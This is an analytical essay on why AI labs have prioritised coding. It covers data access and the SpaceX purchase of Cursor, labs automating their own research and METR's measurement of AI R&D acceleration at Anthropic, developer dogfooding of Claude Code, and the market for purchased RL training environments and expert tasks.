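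Contracts also restrict the loop. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. According to AI Central, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees were using Claude for internal benchmarking. The maker of an independent code editor can therefore see which of Claude's suggestions its users keep, but may not be free to train its own model on them. Anthropic, which supplies the suggestions, may never find out whether developers kept them.

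This gives labs a good reason besides revenue to sell coding tools themselves. Menlo Ventures estimates that sales of the labs' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion.

### What SpaceX bought

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor gives some idea of what access to developers is worth. SpaceX had merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, in February 2026. In April it obtained an option to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it as a partner. It chose to buy, paid entirely in stock, and completed the deal on 14 August.

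xAI was behind in coding. Its Grok 4.3 model ranked 33rd on a coding benchmark run by the start-up Vals AI, according to International Business Times Australia. The same article quotes SpaceX as saying that Cursor generates "valuable developer interaction data", including prompts, rounds of revision and decisions about software design, and that it expected this data to improve the training of Grok. Cursor, for its part, needed computing power. Cursor (2026) told customers that it would now have the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and could build stronger models that cost less to run.

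The $60 billion price reflects more than the data, however. It is about 15 times Cursor's run rate of roughly $4 billion, and Morgan Stanley projected that Cursor could contribute $13 billion to SpaceX's revenue by 2027. A buyer with no interest in training models might have paid a lot for sales growing that fast. SpaceX also acquired Cursor's engineers, who had already worked with SpaceX on Grok 4.5, a model for coding, finance and law that came out in July.

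SpaceX also could not assume that it was free to use all the data Cursor held. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor employees looked into this question in the weeks before SpaceX launched an agent called Grok Bot in August.

On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a cut-off date of 12 November and ruled out giving Cursor any new models before then. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, citing Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated them. According to AI Central, Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data, which he called standard practice in the industry.

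OpenAI had relatively little to lose, because its models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, according to Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell. Its decision is therefore better evidence of how much it wanted to keep its models' outputs from a competitor than of how it valued Cursor's users. On the same day, Anthropic instead promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, even though the editor now belonged to the company that makes Grok. This doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted the developers' data, because it earns money when they use Claude there, but it evidently thought they were worth supplying through a competitor's product.

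## Do labs favour coding because they want to automate their own research?

AI researchers write a lot of code, so a better coding model is useful to a lab even if no customer buys it. If labs have favoured coding for this reason, part of its lead over other capabilities comes from developer priorities rather than commercial demand.

### What the labs say

In an October 2025 podcast interview quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Frontier AI's Economic Engine*, Sholto Douglas gave two reasons for Anthropic's focus on coding. The first was that coding models would help Anthropic do AI research faster. He thought the speed of AI progress depends on how much AI can assist the research, so this was worth working on early. The second was that Anthropic needed revenue to continue the research it considered important, and coding was a huge market full of customers who like trying new tools.

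These reasons overlap. According to Douglas, Anthropic wanted the revenue partly to pay for research, and it chose this market partly because models are easy to train on code. His answer gives some support to every explanation of coding's lead, and he didn't rank them.

OpenAI has set dates for automating research. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected AI systems to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information called an automated researcher a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven) reported that OpenAI had made this goal its "North Star" and was combining several lines of research to achieve it.

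In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, by its own measurements. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide which ideas to pursue.

### Which parts of AI research are programming

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more if its training text included each textbook twice. She writes a program to find and copy the textbooks, changes the training code, and trains two small models, one on each version of the text. She will probably have to work out why one of the training runs crashed. Then she writes a test of what the models learned, compares the results, and decides whether to run a bigger experiment. She may spend most of her week programming, although coming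 up with the idea and deciding whether to pursue it are not programming.

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the results. OpenAI used this scheme to classify the work its research staff give to coding agents. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more work of every kind, and their technical help and monitoring of experiments had grown notably. High-level planning was still a very small part of their output.

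A lab benefits from automating its own research even if it sells nothing, because faster experiments can improve every later model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

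However, the work that a model can't do limits the gain. If a ten-day project includes five days of programming, and a model makes the programming five times faster, the project still takes six days. Even if the programming were instant, it would take five. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Human review became a bottleneck there once engineers were producing much more code.

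A lab that wants to automate its own research should be especially interested in machine-learning engineering, the programming that goes into training and testing models, even though few customers train models themselves. A lab that cared only about revenue would presumably spend more of its effort on websites and business software.

### How much of the work do models do?

The most quoted measure is the share of code that models write. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into the company's production code in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Its leaders have also claimed 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, reports 75 per cent for Google and 20 to 30 per cent for parts of Microsoft's code, and warns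 that companies don't all count the same thing.

Even a consistent count of AI-written code wouldn't measure productivity. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into a gain in engineers' speed. A model could write nearly all of a company's code while the company produced only slightly more than before.

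Anthropic also says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. If, for example, research output is proportional to the square root of useful code, with everything else held fixed, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research. But if models use twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful code only quadruples and research output only doubles.

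Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how much of the company's AI research and development is automated. Its scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

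To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. This method has an obvious weakness, because Claude was judging its own maker's use of Claude. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may also exaggerate the change, because many tasks could have been just below AL4 in February and needed only a small improvement to reach it.

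Anthropic has a more direct test of machine-learning engineering. It asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it does not mean that real training would become 52 times faster.

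That is very rapid improvement at the kind of work a lab would want to automate. But this work is also easy to train on, because a computer can time the code and check its output.

The public benchmarks have the same problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several that a program can score. MLE-bench enters agents in 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, and ranks them against the people who took part. RE-Bench sets seven research-engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under time limits. PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed time to improve small language models by training them further.

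Some tests of this kind have already become too easy for models. On CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic says success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. According to a thread quoted on LessWrong by wunan, all of Anthropic's own tests of AI research were close to saturation by the time of Claude Opus 4.5, so they are of little use for measuring progress since then.

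### Has automation made AI progress faster?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

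METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Improvement was measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

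These estimates are very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

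In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expects from future models. The company says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

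If METR is roughly right, automating research is now worth a great deal to a lab, whatever customers pay for coding tools. But models were already good at coding when the acceleration began around October 2025. The acceleration can therefore explain why labs keep investing in coding, but it can explain why they started only if they expected it.

### Engineering without judgement

AI agents can do much of the engineering in AI research and still do the research badly. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with what they call shadow evaluations, which used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing power to answer each question and write its own paper. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference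 submission.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the researchers' own, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and ended with more than half their API budget unspent.

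The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the results are probably not specific to one model. They don't show how stronger models would do.

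Anthropic reported a much better result in April 2026 on a research problem with a clear score. The problem was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Zero meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between these in a week. Claude-powered agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

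The contrast between agents' engineering and their judgement is evidence that progress depends on how easily a skill can be trained. A lab that wants an automated researcher needs good judgement at least as much as good engineering, because engineering alone leaves people as the bottleneck. If labs' wishes were enough, judgement should have kept up with engineering, yet agents did best where they had a score to improve.

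AI models may be catching up with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what to do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, five months later, 64 per cent of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 others, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

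### Where research and revenue pull apart

Paying customers and AI researchers both want models that can write code, so coding's lead alone doesn't show which group labs had in mind. Labs' choices when the two groups want different things would be better evidence.

The research and commercial motives conflict over computing power because, as MBI Deep Dives points out, GPU time spent on internal research can't be used to serve paying customers. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices. At that rate, 250 working days would come to more than $150,000. OpenAI's own cost is lower than the list price, and it may not have been able to sell all of that capacity. Still, this is a large amount to set aside for staff, and it is better evidence of a research motive than statements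 in an interview.

Labs also use models internally before they sell them. METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026 and were stronger than anything the public had. The delay in releasing them is weak evidence that Anthropic values them more for research than for sales, because a lab needs time to test a model before releasing it, and Anthropic may have had safety reasons to wait.

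Comparing how much models have improved at different kinds of programming could provide a better test. Training code and the code behind a company's website are both fairly easy to check automatically, but the first matters much more to a lab's researchers and the second to its customers. Models should have improved more at training code if labs invested in coding to automate research, and more at equally checkable commercial programming if they invested for revenue. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up can't show which motive was stronger without a comparable test of commercial work.

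The existence of tests that measure how well models do AI research isn't good evidence of this motive either. Labs use them partly to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a company that didn't want to automate its research would still have reason to run them.

### Were the reasons fitted afterwards?

By the time Douglas gave his two reasons, Claude Code had been available for months and was selling quickly. People often explain a success as the result of a plan, and wanting to speed up research is a more flattering explanation than discovering that programmers would pay. The research explanation also appeals to investors, who may value a company more highly if they think its products will help it build better ones.

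The history of Claude Code partly supports this objection. Cherny, its creator, confirmed to Casey Newton that nobody had told him to build a coding product when he joined Anthropic in September 2024. He was trying to learn how to use the company's API, and his small team didn't know whether its experiments would work. So Claude Code itself wasn't built as part of a plan to automate research. But Cherny also said that Anthropic had long focused on business customers, coding and safety. The lab could have had any of several reasons for training its models to code well before it had a coding product.

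Fortune (2026) described another reason for favouring coding. Anthropic planned to develop strong coding abilities first because they would let its models use tools in sophisticated ways, and to test products on technical customers before offering them to others. This is compatible with what Douglas said, but each additional reason makes it harder to know how much any one of them mattered.

OpenAI's targets are less open to the objection, because the company announced them in advance and could have missed them. They are good evidence that OpenAI now wants to automate research, but much weaker evidence about why models became good at coding, since the announcement came only in October 2025, when coding tools were already selling well.

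Budgets and planning documents from 2023 and 2024 would be more convincing than recollections. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR had unusual access, but the details still didn't become public. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a road map and that the information was "commercially sensitive".

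## Do developers improve what they understand and use themselves?

Labs may also have favoured coding without planning to, because the people who build models are programmers. They notice bad code at once and use coding tools all day, but few of them can tell a sound legal brief from a poor one. If this familiarity matters, AI would have improved faster at coding than at legal work even if legal work had sold as well and a computer could have graded it as easily.

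### What a programmer notices

Suppose an engineer at a lab asks a new model for a program that matches customers to their orders, and for a contract clause that limits a supplier's liability. The program works, but she notices that it compares every customer with every order. With 100,000 of each, that means ten billion comparisons, so she writes a training task that rewards a faster method. The clause reads well, but a court would refuse to enforce it. She doesn't know that, so she writes no task about clauses.

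Developers' familiarity with a task helps them judge the model's output, and it could also bring failures to the lab's attention sooner. An engineer who relies on the model for her own work will notice a slow program the same afternoon and can show it to the colleague who trains the model, whereas a customer's lawyer may discover a faulty clause a year later and never tell the lab. Familiarity could affect what a lab chooses to build too, since people more easily think of products that would solve their own problems.

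### How Claude Code began

Claude Code is the best-known product that a lab's engineers first built for themselves. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Boris Cherny says he made the first version in a couple of days while learning to use Anthropic's API. It ran in a terminal, a window for typing commands, so he didn't have to design an interface. When he asked what music he was listening to, Claude wrote a short program to query his music player, an approach he wouldn't have thought of.

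Cherny gave the tool to colleagues out of curiosity. According to Ghaffary, a fifth of Anthropic's engineers started using it on the day of its first internal release, and chief executive Dario Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing them to. Anthropic therefore knew, months before anyone outside could buy the tool, that programmers wanted it.

The choice of coding was at least partly deliberate, though. In Every's *Transcript* of an interview, Cherny calls the design "not intentional at all", but he also describes Clide, a slow coding agent that Anthropic already had as a research project. A colleague rejected Cherny's first piece of code because he had written it by hand. Cherny then gave the task to Clide, which got it nearly right. He told Platformer that Anthropic felt any product it made should involve coding, because this would help it build better coding models and study safety. So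 the engineers' own needs probably determined what kind of coding tool Anthropic built, but the company already had other reasons to prefer coding.

These are one man's recollections of a success, and the Platformer interviewer discloses that his own fiancé works at Anthropic. Cherny built Claude Code on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he felt could already do things that no product let it do. So even if his recollections are accurate, the tool can't have made that model good at coding, although it may have helped with later ones.

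### What staff catch and what they miss

Dogfooding is a company's daily use of its own product. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code with Cherny, told Every that 70 or 80 per cent of Anthropic's technical staff used it every day. She thought their feedback channel received a post every five minutes. As an example of what dogfooding leads to, Cherny said he added a way to run commands from inside Claude Code because he found it annoying to switch between two terminals.

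That made the product more convenient but didn't make the model better at programming. Cherny's more relevant claim is that Anthropic's researchers also use Claude Code and can fix the problems they notice. He gave no example of a model that improved this way, so it is hard to know how much difference this makes.

A lab whose staff use a product heavily has an advantage in diagnosing its faults, because staff can show each other what went wrong. Failures that customers encounter are harder to examine, as Willison (2025) noted when he quoted Anthropic's account of an earlier set of faults. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can look at customers' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback.

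Staff can miss serious faults even in a product they use every day. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. Neither internal use nor Anthropic's tests reproduced the problems at first.

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude did by default, to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results, but customers said they would rather have the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
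- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. Claude kept discarding its earlier reasoning, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The bug got past code review, automated tests and dogfooding.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its replies short. A broader set of tests later found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

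InfoQ (2026) explains that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public. Anthropic said that customers' reports had allowed it to find and fix the faults. One of these customers, Stella Laurenzo, published an audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 of the actions Claude took in them.

So even for coding, the lab needed its customers. Programmers are unusually helpful customers because they can inspect logs and describe faults precisely. This advantage comes from who buys the product, so it counts as an effect of commercial demand rather than of the developers' own expertise.

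### Users as innovators

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation, has long argued that users invent much of what manufacturers later sell. He made this case for laboratory equipment in *The dominant role of users in the scientific instrument innovation process* (1976). According to BBVA OpenMind, he later found that users had developed about 80 per cent of the most important innovations in scientific instruments. Other researchers found the same pattern in oil refining and in machine tools, where gun makers and textile manufacturers were among the early developers.

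Engineers at an AI lab know what their coding tools can't do, and they gain from better ones even if they never sell them, much as a chemist gains from a more precise instrument. Cherny told Every that developers have to solve a problem for themselves before solving it for others. Lawyers also know what they need, but unlike the lab's engineers, they can't retrain a leading model to provide it.

Von Hippel's finding is good evidence that users often make good choices about what to build. It is much weaker evidence about why coding leads, because he started from important innovations and traced who made them. Users could have invented 80 per cent of the advances in instruments even if instruments improved no faster than products whose users invented nothing.

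### What domain knowledge adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of expertise in using a coding agent, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the person seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating measures knowledge of the task's subject, not of programming in general. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catches the case the script gets wrong.

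Claude also judged whether each session achieved what the person wanted. The strictest measure, verified success, also required hard evidence, such as passing tests. The researchers compared sessions that matched on kind of work, subject, estimated value, month and the user's broad occupational group. Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, while people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent.

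A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though that may only be because they are more likely to tell Claude when it has done what they asked.

Claude took about 12 actions per instruction in expert sessions, 2.4 times the roughly five it took in novice ones. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and other factors, each step up the expertise scale was associated with only 9 per cent more actions, or about 41 per cent more over four steps. Most of the raw gap therefore probably reflects who the experts were and which tasks they chose.

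The expertise ratings may also be partly circular. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a person could look like a novice because the session was going badly. Anthropic also couldn't observe what happened to the work afterwards.

The study measured the expertise of people who use a finished model, not of those who train it. Its results still make it plausible that a lab would write better accounting tasks with an accountant's help. But most of the benefit appeared between novice and intermediate users. If the same is true of training, a lab needs only competent accountants, whom it can hire. Programmers' familiarity with code would then have given coding a head start that labs could remove by hiring people who know other fields.

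### Where familiarity wasn't enough

AI researchers presumably understand research better than any other work, yet models still do parts of it badly. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment could see what was wrong with the agents' papers, but that doesn't give developers an easy, reliable way to score such work for training.

Robotics also fits the claim poorly. Many AI researchers have worked with robots for years, but robots are still far behind coding agents. A robot's attempts are slow, can break things and are hard to simulate.

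Chess and Go suggest that developers don't always need expertise either. Programs for both games came to play far better than the people who wrote them. Those people couldn't have judged the best moves, but they didn't have to, because the result of the game provided the score.

Cursor's founders were programmers, but they began with a "copilot for mechanical engineers", partly because they expected little competition, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern*. They had avoided coding because it seemed too competitive, but turned to it about six months later with a product they wanted to use themselves. Contrary Research says that mechanical engineering was outside their expertise and also lacked accessible training data. Either problem could have been enough to stop them, so the switch doesn't clearly show that familiarity mattered.

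Differences within coding may be better evidence. Cherny told Platformer that coding was "solved" only for the kind he does, on fairly new and simple programs, and that models still make mistakes in the huge, complicated ones that some customers have. This gap would fit the idea that developers improve what they use themselves, because a lab's engineers mostly see failures in their own code. But small programs are also easier for a model to handle, so the gap may have nothing to do with who uses the model.

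Anthropic has since tried to serve people unlike its own engineers. Customers were using Claude Code for work other than programming, and one had installed a terminal just to do their tax returns. In *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, Nolan (2026) reports that Cherny's team responded by building Cowork, a version for people who don't program, in about a week and a half. So a team of programmers can build for other people once it sees them struggling with a tool made for engineers.

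Making Cowork good at that work may take longer. Cherny told Platformer that this was new for Anthropic because "most of our team works on coding and we just build for ourselves". His solution was to use Cowork all day and talk to customers. He noticed at once when it booked his travel and chose a hotel that he thought cost about $5,000 a night, but he might not notice a wrong deduction in a tax return.

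### What would show that familiarity matters

The simplest test would be whether a lab's models improve in a field after it hires experts, but labs usually increase their spending on the field at the same time. A lab that hires doctors probably also buys medical data and assigns researchers to medicine, and any improvement could come from those. A fairer comparison would need two labs with similar medical budgets and graders, only one of which has doctors working alongside the people who train the model. If that lab's models became better at medicine, and only after the doctors arrived, the developers' familiarity with medicine would be a good explanation.

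The doctors' role at the lab would matter too. Doctors who grade answers as contractors improve the lab's judgement, but they don't depend on the model in their own practice and have little say in what the lab builds. If they helped as much as staff doctors who use the model with their own patients, dogfooding would add little, and a lab could buy the expertise it needs.

Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration of benchmarks on programming to convenience, but the people who design benchmarks tend to be programmers themselves, so familiarity would produce the same pattern. Counting benchmarks wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

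Comparing models' skill across programming languages might be more practical. Willison noticed from Anthropic's code examples that the company uses Python and JAX, a numerical computing library, in part of the system that runs its models. If familiarity matters, models should be better with the languages and libraries that labs use than with others that are equally easy to test, equally common in public code and equally important to customers.

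## Which kinds of work do labs buy training data and environments for?

A lab that employs few doctors or accountants can buy training tasks from a company that recruits these professionals to write them. These purchases are better evidence of a lab's priorities than interviews, because a lab that wants its models to do better bookkeeping has to pay for bookkeeping tasks, but they are weaker evidence of why the lab chose bookkeeping.

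### Who sells, who buys and what they trade

The best-known sellers include Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which recruit professionals as contractors, supervise them and sell the resulting expert data (tasks, answers and scoring guides). All four now sell RL environments too, according to Barber and Denain, who studied the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026. One founder told them that such firms' main advantage is that "they have the guys", so they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire.

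Specialist start-ups concentrate on environments. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 such start-ups, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Mechanize builds software-engineering tasks. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, which copies applications such as Salesforce and Excel, reached a valuation of $750 million. Deeptune spent two years copying hundreds of business applications and described its products to Fortune (2026) as "flight simulators" for AI. Mercor announced in July 2026 that it would buy Deeptune.

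A typical purchase might be a copy of Excel, a table of raw sales data, an instruction to summarise revenue by region, and a grader that compares the model's summary with a correct one. The same copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one, such as fixing a bug in a code repository so that the code passes a set of tests. For work that software can't easily check, such as financial analysis, experts write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025) describes writing rubrics as a growing part of Mercor's business.

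The buyers are mostly a handful of labs. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build general-purpose models, according to financial documents seen by The Information. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). SemiAnalysis believes Anthropic buys environments from more than a dozen companies and is often a new seller's first customer, while OpenAI uses fewer sellers but spends more on data overall.

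### What people in the industry told Epoch AI

Barber and Denain had calls with nine people and received written answers from nine more, all of whom worked at environment start-ups, leading labs or newer, smaller AI developers. Barber and Denain quote them anonymously and don't give spending by field, so the study is better evidence of what labs have started or stopped wanting than of how much they buy.

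Mathematics and code came first, and one researcher said they were still the most plentiful. Mathematics tasks are cheap to produce because a problem with a known answer usually needs no simulated environment. But one interviewee thought that "math might be shrinking", and a founder said that mathematics tasks do less to improve other capabilities. These are two people's impressions, and even if labs are buying fewer mathematics tasks, they may not be training less on mathematics, since they can reuse the problems they already have.

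Coding was still a major source of demand, which Barber and Denain attribute to the size of the market and the gains that training on code had already produced. Labs had also begun to ask for more realistic coding environments, in which a model uses a project tracker and a code editor as an engineer would. Work in these environments is harder to grade because many solutions may pass the tests even though some are much better designed than others.

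Business workflows, such as filing an expense report, making slides from a brief or updating a customer's record, were growing fastest, or at least interviewees were most excited about them. One founder, who sells environments and so has an interest in saying this, expected them to "explode" in 2026. Reporting on the labs is consistent with that prediction. Palazzolo writes in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* that the labs were teaching models to use Salesforce, Zendesk's customer-support software and Cerner's health-records software.

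Money spent on these workflows doesn't always buy useful training. A researcher at one lab complained that many sellers' copies of websites have so many bugs that the copies are worthless. One founder said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher at one of the newer developers asked how a company could be sure that its contractors weren't using language models. A lab that doubled its budget for accounting tasks might therefore get much less than twice as many good tasks.

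### What a thousand tasks cost

Barber and Denain collected these prices from their interviewees and from SemiAnalysis:

| What the lab buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A seller's contract for one quarter | Often six or seven figures |

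Two founders independently said that a lab pays four to five times as much for exclusive use.

Suppose a lab buys 1,000 bookkeeping tasks. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, so the budget would be:

| | At $200 a task | At $2,000 a task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Computing | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Total | $2.6 million | $4.4 million |
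| Computing's share | 92% | 55% |

Computing costs more than the tasks in both cases, but only slightly more when the tasks are expensive. If $2,000 is the ordinary price and the lab pays four times as much for exclusive use, the tasks cost $8 million, far more than the computing.

The $2,400 comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that the lab trains on the task five times. Those 160 million tokens would cost $2,400 at $15 per million. They concluded that labs should buy better tasks, because cheap ones waste expensive computing. In the example, replacing a $200 task with a $2,000 one raises the combined cost of the task and computing by 69 per cent, so the better task is worthwhile if the model learns at least 1.7 times as much from it.

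Mechanize sells the kind of task that this argument favours, and the argument's assumptions are open to question. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year. Attempts at the time averaged about 100,000, which would give only $480. The $15 was what customers paid to use xAI's Grok 4, and a lab's own costs are presumably lower, although Erdil and colleagues reply that the lab could have sold that computing power. On the Alignment Forum, jsd quoted a looser estimate of $10 to $1,000 for training on a hard software task. Training on it five times would cost $50 to $5,000, so either the tasks or the computing could cost more.

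The most quoted figure for the whole market is the more than $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments in the following year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information cited by Barber and Denain. This may have been a plan or only an idea. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to five million tasks. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) put Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and forecast that labs' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic spent $90 million and that grew fivefold, the total would be $450 million, less than half the amount discussed. Venture capital firms usually have more reason to exaggerate a market like this than to play it down, which makes the lower figure more credible, but it is still an outsider's estimate.

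Labs' purchases from outside companies are a small part of what they invest. Even $1 billion would be about 5 per cent of the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. A field whose tasks are cheap to buy but take models a long time to attempt could use a lot of computing power and account for little of this spending.

### No public breakdown by field

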